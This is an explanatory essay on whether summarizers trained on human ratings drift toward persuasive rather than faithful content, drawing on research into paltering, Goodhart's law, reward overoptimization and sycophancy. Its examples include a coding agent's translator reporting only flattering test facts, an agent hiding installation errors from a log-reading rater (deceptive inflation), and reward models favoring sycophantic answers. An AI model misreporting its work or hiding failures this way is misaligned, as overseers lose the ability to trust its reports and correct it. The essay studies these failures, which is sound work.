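# Do summarizers trained on human ratings learn to select what convinces over what is faithful?

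## What is the difference between a convincing summary and a faithful one?

*Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) follows the usual definition of automatic summarization, in which a program picks out what matters most in a source and gives a particular reader a shorter version of it. The source may be a news article, a forum post, or something no person could read directly, such as the internal state of another machine. Early summarizers copied sentences from the source, while language models write their own. Developers commonly train these models on people's judgments of which outputs are better.

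People who rate a summary report how good it looks to them. Readers need a summary that leaves them believing roughly what they would have believed after reading the whole source. Summaries that look good usually do this, but the worry is that a model trained enough on ratings will learn to produce ones that look good and don't.

### True sentences, false impressions

Researchers who study summarization mostly check whether each statement in a summary follows from the source, and they call a summary that passes "faithful". This check catches invented facts but not a bad choice of true ones. Zhang and colleagues showed this with the most literal kind of summary, which programs assemble by copying text from the source. Annotators read 1,600 of these summaries, made by 16 programs from 100 news articles, and found some problem in 30%. Many of the problems came from joining copied text badly.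 One program copied the remark that more than 200 climbers have died on Everest and joined it to a fragment about cleaning up trash, so the climbers seem to have died picking up litter. But in 4.9% of the summaries, the text was joined properly and annotators still found the result misleading. This category includes selections whose mood differs sharply from the article's. None of the 16 programs had learned from human ratings, so 4.9% is roughly how often careless selection misleads without that training.

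A stricter definition of "faithful" serves readers better. Under this definition, a summary is faithful if someone who reads only the summary comes away with beliefs close to those the whole source would support. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used nearly the same standard when they trained summarizers at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They judged a summary by how well it conveyed a post to someone who could not read the post.

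*What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a test for news previews, the headline and image that appear on social media. The test compares what a person would gather from the preview alone with what they would gather from the full article. A preview is misleading if the two readings differ substantially on what happened or what it implies, even if its wording is correct. In the paper's first example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article is about public concern that aggressive operations are hitting ordinary immigrants. Language models simulated the two readings, and human annotators agreed with the resulting labels more than 94% of the time.

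The omissions that Li and colleagues found were mostly small, such as missing background rather than a complete change of frame. For the misleading previews they kept, a new headline at most three words longer could fix the problem, so lack of space had not forced the omission. Small omissions are also hard to catch. Even with the full article available, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B flagged only 42% of the misleading previews, and the 235-billion-parameter version flagged 76%.

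People sometimes mislead others deliberately by paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. In its hypothetical example, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate. While negotiating her offer, the recruiter tells her that the firm received more than 100 résumés and interviewed the ten strongest applicants. Both statements are true, but they lead her to conclude that she has serious rivals. Claiming that three others could do the job would be a lie by commission. Staying silent when she guesses aloud that such people exist would be a lie by omission. A misleading summary is closer to paltering than to a lie by omission, because the reader draws conclusions from statements the summary makes.

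*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "paltering" to AI systems, with the example of an assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out its high risks. Rogers and colleagues use the term for someone who intends to mislead, and it is far from clear that a summarizer intends anything. Liang and colleagues therefore look at the outcomes a system prioritizes, which they call its effective intent. For most purposes, paltering can be defined without either kind of intent, as misleading someone with statements that are each true, whatever process selected them.

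Many distortions in summaries have nothing to do with persuasion. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares the framing of sources and summaries for four older language models. Most changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and the small model Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. With product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which flattens the review rather than making it more persuasive. In the experiments of *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026), models often dropped content and blurred who had said what when summarizing news, and did so more often than when retelling the same events as stories. Errors like these have no obvious direction, but training on human ratings could push them toward what raters find convincing.

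### Summaries of a machine

A learned translator is a model that turns another model's internal states or messages into human language. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) built an early one in *Translating Neuralese*. They worked with pairs of programs that learn to play cooperative games by sending each other lists of numbers, a code the researchers nicknamed neuralese. They had no example translations to learn from, because nobody speaks both neuralese and a human language. So they looked for the human phrase that would give a listener the same beliefs as the original message. They measured the mismatch in beliefs with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

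Andreas and colleagues also considered choosing the phrase that makes the listener act correctly, and they give an example of how this goes wrong. A speaker must describe a hexagon in a language that only has words for "few sides" and "many sides", and the listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. "Many" gives the listener the most accurate picture of the shape, but "few" makes listeners pull the right lever, so a translator that aims at correct action has to say "few". Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve belief rather than behavior because they wanted people to understand the machine. The action-based translator gives up truth for success at a task rather than for approval, but it involves the same choice between informing listeners accurately and getting the desired response from them.

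More recent translators work on language models themselves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, even begin training theirs on a text-summarization task. Like a summarizer, such a translator turns a rich state into a short message, and its reader gets only the message. The translator's case is worse because a suspicious reader of a news summary can open the article, while the raw state of a neural network is a list of numbers that a person can't interpret by looking at it.

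### Four facts and room for two

An invented example helps to fix ideas. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that writes and tests software on its own, has finished a change to an online shop. Its internal state holds four facts:

- (a) 48 of 50 tests pass;
- (b) both failures are in payments;
- (c) the work finished early;
- (d) the agent skipped the refund tests.

An engineer must decide whether to release the change. Given all four facts, a sensible engineer would put the probability that the release is safe at 0.30. But the engineer sees only a translator's message, which has room for two facts. The table shows three messages the translator could send, the belief each one produces, and the rating it would get from engineers who see only the message. The last column is the squared distance between the engineer's belief and 0.30.

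| Facts in the message | Belief that the release is safe | Rating out of 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 48 of 50 tests pass; (c) finished early | 0.90 | 4.6 | 0.36 |
| (a) 48 of 50 tests pass; (b) both failures are in payments | 0.45 | 3.4 | 0.0225 |
| (b) both failures are in payments; (d) refund tests skipped | 0.25 | 2.9 | 0.0025 |

All three messages are true. Persuasive selection means choosing what people will rate highly, regardless of what it leads them to believe. Here, that means reporting the pass count and the early finish. Faithful selection means choosing what leaves readers with the most accurate beliefs, which in this case is the payment failures and the skipped refund tests. The best-rated message has 144 times the squared error of the worst-rated one.

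The numbers in this example were chosen to make ratings and accuracy conflict. If all 50 tests had passed with none skipped, the pass count would probably have been both the most welcome fact and the most informative one. The faithful message is the one that brings the engineer closest to 0.30, which need not be the gloomiest. It leaves the engineer at 0.25, slightly too pessimistic, and would be the wrong choice if another pair landed closer. Faithfulness also depends on the question. For a manager who only wants to know when the agent will be free for its next job, the early finish is the only fact that matters.

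### How ratings become a training signal

The standard way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, used it to train summarizers on Reddit posts. They first trained a model to predict summaries that people had written. Then labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post and said which was better. Before seeing the post, the labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because ambiguities are easy to miss once you know the story.

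Even careful people can find these comparisons hard. In one post, a woman dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14, she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and her bridal party is in disarray. One candidate summary mentioned the bridal party but also said she was unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never says. The other said only that she expected to cry like a baby and offend her mother-in-law. Stiennon and colleagues call the second summary entirely accurate but say it misses the essence of the post. Four labelers preferred the inaccurate summary, and three preferred the accurate one. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the tension between accuracy and coverage, so it doesn't indicate how often that tension arises.

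Training then needs far more judgments than people can supply; each of the main runs by Stiennon and colleagues went through a million summaries. So a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the labelers' choices. It takes a post x and a summary y and outputs a number r(x, y). Training fits these numbers so that the probability that a labeler prefers summary y₁ to summary y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

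where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A lead of one point corresponds to a preference of about 73%. Only differences between scores matter, so the scores by themselves carry no absolute standard of quality.

Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the summarizer, which in this role goes by the name of policy, towards summaries that score well. The policy maximizes the score minus a penalty:

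R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model would write it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own summaries, is again the KL divergence, which here measures how far the policy has drifted from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where there is some reason to trust the reward model's scores.

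Best-of-n sampling is a cruder method that doesn't use reinforcement learning. It draws n summaries from the supervised model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Its drift is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for 8 samples and 5.2 for 512.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that commercial developers repeat this loop with fresh comparisons and updated reward models. RLHF is only one part of how they finish a model today. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, discusses it alongside reinforcement learning on problems where a program can verify the answer. Summaries have no such answer key, so human judgment is the natural signal, and Lambert calls the reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective".

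### Two gaps

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. True quality is what the developers want. Experts without a time limit can often determine it, but having them check every output is impractical. The human rating is the judgment a person gives after inspecting the output, usually alone and under a time limit. The predicted rating is the reward model's output. Reward-model error is the gap between the predicted rating and the rating people would give, while rater error is the gap between the human rating and true quality.

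Suppose that in the release example the reward model predicts the ratings of 4.6, 3.4 and 2.9 exactly. Training still pushes the translator towards the pass count and the early finish, because the fault is in the ratings themselves. Now suppose instead that the translator happens to produce a message that repeats the word "verified" forty times, and the reward model gives it full marks. Any engineer would reject that message immediately, so the fault is in the reward model.

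The two faults need different fixes. Developers can show labelers the forty repetitions of "verified", collect the low ratings and retrain the reward model. More ratings of the same kind won't fix the reassuring message, because people like it and the reward model would only learn more precisely how much.

The KL penalty helps just as unevenly. It is heavy for writing "verified" forty times, because the supervised model would almost never do that, but small for the reassuring message, which is ordinary prose. If a translator went from sending the three messages equally often to sending only the reassuring one, its KL divergence from its starting point would be log 3, or about 1.1. The larger of the two final summarizers that Stiennon and colleagues trained had a KL divergence of 14 from the supervised model.

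Wen and colleagues consider exploiting raters more harmful than exploiting a reward model, because people can reject a bad output once they recognize it, but they don't recognize one that exploits them. They also expect exploiting raters to be harder to learn. The policy trains on predicted ratings, not human ones, so a trick that works on the reward model must also work on people. But the reward model was itself trained on people's choices, and if it has learned their weaknesses along with their standards, the trick may well work on them too.

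## Why would ratings reward convincing content?

Training can produce misleading summaries even if no rater prefers them. Raters may value faithfulness, but a confident tone or welcome news can also make a summary look better to them, and a model trained on their ratings learns from everything that influenced those ratings. A simple calculation shows under what conditions selecting for high ratings makes summaries less faithful. It assumes that the reward model predicts human ratings exactly, so any failure comes from rater error.

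### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose the rating of a summary is the sum

A = F + P,

where F is the summary's faithfulness and P is its persuasiveness, meaning everything that raises or lowers the rating for reasons other than faithfulness. The summaries a model might write of one source differ in both. Suppose also that F and P follow a joint normal distribution, in which each has a bell curve and ρ is the correlation between them.

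Best-of-n sampling keeps the summary with the highest A. To find how faithful that summary is, start with a single one. With normal variables, expected faithfulness changes in a straight line with the rating: a summary rated one point above average is on average Cov(F, A) / SD(A)² more faithful than average, where Cov stands for covariance and SD for standard deviation. The best of n ratings is on average m(n) × SD(A) above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying the two gives

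expected gain in F = m(n) × Cov(F, A) / SD(A).

The gain in P has the same form, with Cov(P, A) in place of Cov(F, A). Because A contains F, the covariance has two parts:

Cov(F, A) = SD(F)² + ρ × SD(F) × SD(P).

For example, when n = 16, m(n) is about 1.77. If faithfulness and persuasiveness are independent, with SD(F) = 1 and SD(P) = 2, then Cov(F, A) is 1 and SD(A) is √5, or about 2.24. Faithfulness gains 1.77 × 1 / 2.24 ≈ 0.79, and persuasiveness gains 1.77 × 4 / 2.24 ≈ 3.16. Selection raises persuasiveness four times as much as faithfulness, but the winning summary is still more faithful, on average, than a random one.

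If the correlation is instead −0.7, the more persuasive summaries tend to be the less faithful ones. Cov(F, A) becomes 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, and SD(A) falls to about 1.48. Faithfulness drops by 0.48, while persuasiveness rises by 3.10, almost as much as before.

| Correlation of F and P | Change in faithfulness | Change in persuasiveness | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.33 | +3.34 | +4.67 |
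| 0 | +0.79 | +3.16 | +3.95 |
| −0.3 | +0.36 | +3.08 | +3.44 |
| −0.5 | 0 | +3.06 | +3.06 |
| −0.7 | −0.48 | +3.10 | +2.62 |

A developer who looks only at ratings sees the last column, which shows an improvement in every row.

Selection makes summaries less faithful when Cov(F, A) is negative, which means when

ρ < −SD(F) / SD(P).

In the example, the threshold is −0.5. A correlation can't go below −1, so harm also requires persuasiveness to vary more than faithfulness. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) derives the same coefficient for a goal and a proxy error that are jointly normal. It assumes that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out the harmful case, and finds that the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. Summaries could easily violate that assumption. If a capable model's candidates are all fairly accurate, they will differ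 mainly in how persuasive they are.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The mildest form, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart, arises whenever a proxy and a goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. The independent row of the table is an example. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that with independent normal noise, the goal's share of the proxy's gain equals its share of the proxy's variance, which here is one fifth. If that were the only problem, more selection would always help, but by less than the ratings suggest.

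In the −0.7 row, higher-rated candidates tend to be less faithful even before selection. Developers could miss this if they test the ratings on a mixed collection that includes bad summaries full of invented facts, because ratings and faithfulness will probably rise together across the whole collection. But training chooses between fluent summaries that the same model wrote of the same source, and among those, higher ratings may go with lower faithfulness.

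The sign of the covariance matters for reinforcement learning too. With normal variables, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β changes average faithfulness by Cov(F, A) / β, so a weaker penalty makes the change larger but doesn't affect its sign. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result without assuming normality. For any measurable property of a model's outputs, best-of-n sampling raises its average exactly when the property has a positive covariance with U^(n−1), where U is the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than a given output. For large n, only the top-scoring outputs have much weight, so the effect depends on how common the property is among them.

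Shapira and colleagues tested the idea on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is wrong. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then ran best-of-n sampling with a different model. Sycophancy rose with n on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others.

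This is good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts the direction of the change. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the scores came from reward models, whose errors could have produced some of the gaps. Raters may also find it easier to notice when a model agrees with a falsehood than when it leaves out an unwelcome truth.

### Competition for space

A length limit is one reason to expect faithfulness (F) and persuasiveness (P) to be negatively correlated. Suppose a summary has room for k facts, each either a needed but unwelcome fact that adds f to faithfulness or a flattering one that adds p to persuasiveness. Every flattering fact takes the place of an unwelcome one, so F and P have a correlation of exactly −1. The condition for harm then reduces to p > f, meaning that selection removes the unwelcome facts if flattering ones add more to the rating.

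Raters in this model value unwelcome facts too. Without a limit, adding one would always raise the rating by f, so the best-rated summary would contain every fact. With a limit, a flattering fact can displace an unwelcome one if raters value it even slightly more, as the early finish can displace the skipped refund tests in the translator's two-fact message to the engineer. In that example, bad news also lowers the rating directly, which would lower the correlation even if there were plenty of room.

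Actual summaries differ in more than their choice of facts. Clear writing, for instance, both helps the reader understand the source and makes a good impression, which raises the correlation again. The model predicts the direction of a tight limit's effect, but only measurement could show whether the correlation in a particular system falls below the threshold.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system whose goal has several attributes that compete for shared resources, and a proxy that rewards only some of them. They prove that if optimizing the proxy converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. The outcome is usually less severe with human ratings, because raters give some credit to most of what they care about. But raters can't mark a summary down for omitting a fact if they don't know it is missing.

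### Raters who see only part of what happened

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early OpenAI experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rated its attempts to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but appeared to be holding it. The raters wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but they couldn't tell from the video that it hadn't, so they gave these attempts good ratings and rewarded the wrong behavior.

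*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in such cases. In its model, the AI system sees everything, while the rater sees only partial observations, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers whichever behavior has the higher expected value under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF then learns how good each outcome looks to the rater. Averaging this over a policy's outcomes gives its apparent value, as distinct from its true value, which averages how good the outcomes are.

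The rater can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error is the amount by which an outcome looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse. Both are zero when the rater is right. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, in each case by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
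- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value.

Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, illustrated both behaviors with childhood chores in an interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who sweeps dirt under the couch inflates the parents' view of the house. A child who carries the broom through the living room on every trip so the parents will see it overjustifies. The cleaning is real, but it takes longer and interrupts the parents' television. Emmons also stressed that the definitions don't depend on intent. A system could learn either behavior by trial and error, without any idea of what the rater believes.

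The main theorem assumes that observations depend on events without any randomness, and that training finds a policy with the highest possible apparent value. If that policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest apparent value, then the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy, averaging over its outcomes,

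overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent value − true value.

The trained policy has a higher apparent value (A) than the best policy and a lower true value (F), so its persuasiveness (P = A − F) is larger. P also equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best policy. A policy can therefore become more persuasive by making bad work look good or by putting effort into proving that good work is good.

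A small example from the paper shows both. An agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. The rater sees only the log. Stopping after the drivers gives a total value of 1. Going on to install CUDA raises the total to 11 if it succeeds and lowers it to −4 if it fails, or to −5 if the agent suppressed the error message. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

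| Policy after installing the drivers | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

In case 1, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees no mention of it puts the chance of a hidden failure at 50%. The rater therefore values a silent log at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2 and a visible error at −4. As a result, RLHF selects hiding errors over honest logging, even though hiding them is truly worse. This behavior is called deceptive inflation. Hiding errors stops improving the rating only when the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6.

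Making the rater more suspicious does not always help. In case 2, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But the rater now puts the chance of a hidden failure at 90%, and so values a silent log at −4.4, lower than a visible error. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts the installation anyway, with full logging, to show that it hid nothing. This is called overjustification, and it lowers the true value by 3.5 points. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on the ratings of a simulated rater, the agents behaved as the theory predicts in both cases.

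Lang and colleagues' model leaves out systems that tell the rater directly how their work went, as a summarizer or translator does. The equation behind the theorem still holds if the message replaces the log, since it only compares how good things look with how good they are. Deceptive inflation by a summarizer would resemble the paltering message about passing tests. Overjustification might mean that the summarizer fills the summary with evidence of its own diligence. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who spends all of a weekly hour with an advisor going through last week's work in detail. The advisor learns more about that work, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

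The model optimistically assumes that raters correctly calculate expected values from their beliefs. Lang and colleagues expect problems to be at least as bad in practice as in the model. However, the theorem doesn't establish how much worse the trained policy is than the best one. The difference could be small, and it depends on the task and on what the rater believes.

### When ratings still favor faithful summaries

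The argument for harm weakens if raters can easily check the source. A rater who reads the full error output scores a hidden failure at its true value, so hiding it doesn't raise the rating. In the first model, checking makes persuasiveness vary less, and once it varies less than faithfulness, selection can't be harmful, whatever the correlation between the two.

Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true value are equal for a rater who knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, even if the rater can't see the source. Such a rater can learn from what the policy leaves out. For example, an engineer who knew that the translator mentions refund tests whenever they pass would treat a message that didn't mention them as a warning. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and in practice a rater would also have to keep up with a policy that changes throughout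 training.

Developers could instead estimate what raters believe and interpret the ratings accordingly. Lang and colleagues tried this correction in four small tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs were known exactly, and it produced the best policy in three. In the fourth, case 1 above, the agent still hid errors because the ratings fit more than one account of what the rater valued. Since nobody can write down a real person's beliefs about everything an AI system might have done, Lang and Forré have proposed, only in theory so far, modeling beliefs about a few important features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball.

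Persuasive content may also be informative. An engineer who remembers a costly payment bug might well rate the message that reports payment failures highest. The correlation would then be positive, and selection would improve faithfulness more than in the independent case. Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy results suggest that this isn't rare. On most of the questions they tested, the reward models favored the correction, and selection made the answers more truthful. They also point out that the effect shrinks when the model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because selection then has few alternatives to choose from.

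Light optimization limits the loss of faithfulness, though how it does so depends on the shape of the ratings' distribution. With normal variables and the −0.7 correlation from the table, faithfulness falls by 0.15 even when n is only 2 samples, by 0.48 when n is 16 and by about 0.82 when n is 512.

With other distributions, selection can help at first and hurt later. Suppose 20% of a model's summaries are misleading. Raters catch 19 of every 20 of these and rate them below every faithful summary, but the rest, which make up 1% of all summaries, are so convincing that they get the highest rating. Picking the higher-rated of two summaries cuts the misleading share from 20% to 5.6%. Picking the top-rated of 16 brings it back up to 15%, and with 512 it is over 99%, because the sample almost always contains one of the convincing misleading summaries. These raters protect well against light optimization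 but provide almost no protection against heavy optimization, so a trial run with little selection would not reveal the problem.

Heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values far more often than a normal distribution does, raise a similar concern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find that Goodhart's law is very weak when the gap between measure and goal is normal and independent of the goal. When the gap follows a power law, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal among the top scorers, and it may be better to stop optimizing. A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that under heavy-tailed error, a policy can get a very high reward with only a small penalty while its true quality stays low. This danger lies mainly in reward-model error, because a reward model's score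 has no ceiling, whereas a person's rating on a five-point scale can't have a heavy tail.

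## What happened to the first summarizers trained on human ratings?

OpenAI's first two attempts to train summarizers on human ratings ran into both kinds of error. The 2019 model learned to copy whole sentences, apparently because its raters rewarded copying. The 2020 models wrote much better summaries, but the ones that researchers deliberately overtrained produced text that the reward model scored highly and people disliked.

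### Smart copiers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used RLHF to train the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Freelance labelers read each text and picked the best of four candidate summaries. Labeling continued throughout training so that the reward model could keep up as the summaries changed. The largest runs used 60,000 judgments.

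Labelers preferred summaries from the model trained on their ratings to those of a GPT-2 trained on human-written examples for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. They also preferred them to the human-written summaries for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. That last result worried Ziegler and colleagues, and when they looked at the summaries they saw mostly copied text. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

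They called it a "smart copier" because it varied which sentences it copied. It began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". But GPT-2 skipped such openings even without the training, so the ratings may have taught the model only to copy.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying, which nobody had built into the system. One is that copying was the easiest way to follow the instructions, which told labelers to penalize information missing from the source and didn't mention copying. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, its copied summaries were accurate, and training reinforced the copying. The other explanation is that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy, since checking that a sentence appears in an article is much faster than deciding whether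 a paraphrase is right. Ziegler and colleagues don't report how many labelers did this.

If they did, the shortcut was a rather good one. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves and counted how many made only statements that the source supported:

| Summarizer | Accurate on Reddit | Accurate on news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
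| Trained on human-written summaries, then on ratings | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on ratings only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models trained on human-written summaries paraphrased more, but badly, swapping names and merging sentences in ways that made the results false. A sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. In terms of the earlier calculation, copying raised the rating for a reason other than faithfulness, but it correlated positively with accuracy, so selecting for it made the summaries more accurate.

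A summary can be accurate in this narrow sense and still be unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues' misleading summaries also consisted of copied text. A labeler who only checks that the sentences appear in the source doesn't judge whether they were the right ones to pick. The 2019 labelers may have given very little weight to which facts the model chose. Nobody measured that, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the model learned to choose facts that pleased them.

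Some evidence suggests that the labelers and the researchers had different standards. In an appendix table, two researchers chose the same Reddit summary out of four 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler only 38%. Guessing would give 25%. If the labelers did agree more with each other than with the researchers, they probably shared a criterion that the researchers didn't. But the margins of error are wide, and the main text puts agreement between researchers and labelers at 46%, so the evidence is weak.

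Ziegler and colleagues wrote that their results revealed a mismatch between the quality they wanted and the quality the labelers judged. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it, since a high score would then mean only that the model had learned what those people reward.

### A second attempt with closer supervision

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, set out to fix the labeling. They sent out comparisons in large batches instead of collecting data continuously, which had let poor labelers' judgments into training before anyone noticed. They paid labelers by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removes one reason to take shortcuts. In paid training, new labelers learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers dismissed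 those who performed worst.

Labelers wrote down their first interpretation of each summary, saw the post, and then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The instructions put "essence", or how well the summary represents the post, ahead of clarity and accuracy. In a separate exercise, labelers scored accuracy from 1 to 7. They were explicitly told to mark down paltering, since a summary could earn a 7 only if it had no incorrect statements "or misleading implications".

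The extra work was effective. On a sample of comparisons between two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, give or take 2 points, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, give or take 4. Guessing would give 50%. For the whole training set, the estimated agreement between labelers and researchers was a little lower, at about 73%.

The posts came from a public collection of about 3 million, each with a summary by its author. Stiennon and colleagues filtered these down to 123,169. They kept only posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), to limit the influence of length on the judgments. More than half of the posts came from a single forum about relationships. The labelers made 64,832 comparisons of summaries.

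The reward model trained on these comparisons by minimizing

loss(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))],

where y₁ is the summary the labeler preferred, y₂ is the other one, and E is the average over all comparisons. The loss is small when the preferred summary scores well ahead and large when it scores well behind. A three-point lead for the right summary costs 0.05, while a three-point lead for the wrong one costs 3.05. The summarizer then maximized the penalized reward described earlier, with the penalty's weight β set to 0.05 in the main runs.

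Labelers preferred the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries even more often, partly because they were longer. With length held equal, labelers still preferred them to the human-written summaries about 65% of the time.

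Labelers also rated summaries on separate seven-point scales. Training on comparisons improved coherence, accuracy and, most of all, coverage. The larger model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. It also copied slightly less of its wording from the posts than the supervised model did.

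By these measures, training on ratings made summaries more faithful, which is evidence against the claim that summarizers trained this way always drift towards whatever convinces. But the conditions made unfaithful summaries easier to catch. No post was longer than 512 tokens, and every labeler read the post before choosing, so they had a good chance of noticing when a summary left out the main point. Later work moved on to summaries of whole books, which are harder for raters to check.

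The 2020 experiment also casts some doubt on how bad the 2019 labelers were. One reason to suspect them was that they preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary. The new, carefully trained labelers did too, scoring the opening sentences 6.23 out of 7 on average and the human-written summaries 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues reviewed 143 of these judgments and found 20 in which the opening sentences scored at least three points higher. The labelers had good reasons for these choices. In 13 of them, the human-written summary left out a key point, often because its writer had assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

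The two groups did seem to differ on Reddit posts. The 2019 labelers preferred a post's first three sentences to its author's summary 97% of the time, whereas in 2020, summaries copied from the title or the first sentences did poorly. The comparison is imperfect because Stiennon and colleagues had filtered out many weak author-written summaries. Still, Reddit posts often begin with greetings and background, so preferring their opening lines is much harder to defend.

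### Training past the peak

Overoptimization means training past the point where higher predicted ratings correspond to better outputs. To find out when this happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labelers then compared each summarizer's output with the human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the labelers' approval fell, although the reward model predicted a continued rise. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

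An appendix shows summaries from an overoptimized model, which had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 for the final models. One poster's own summary said that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It then mentions bad effects on his fitness, includes profanity, and ends with "pls".

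The other samples follow almost the same template. Somebody stubbornly does something, often despite a "reasonable compromise". This is "negatively effecting" two areas of life, and the writer begs for help. The summaries use this template for both a landlord who hasn't repaired a fridge and a girlfriend who still talks to her ex. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

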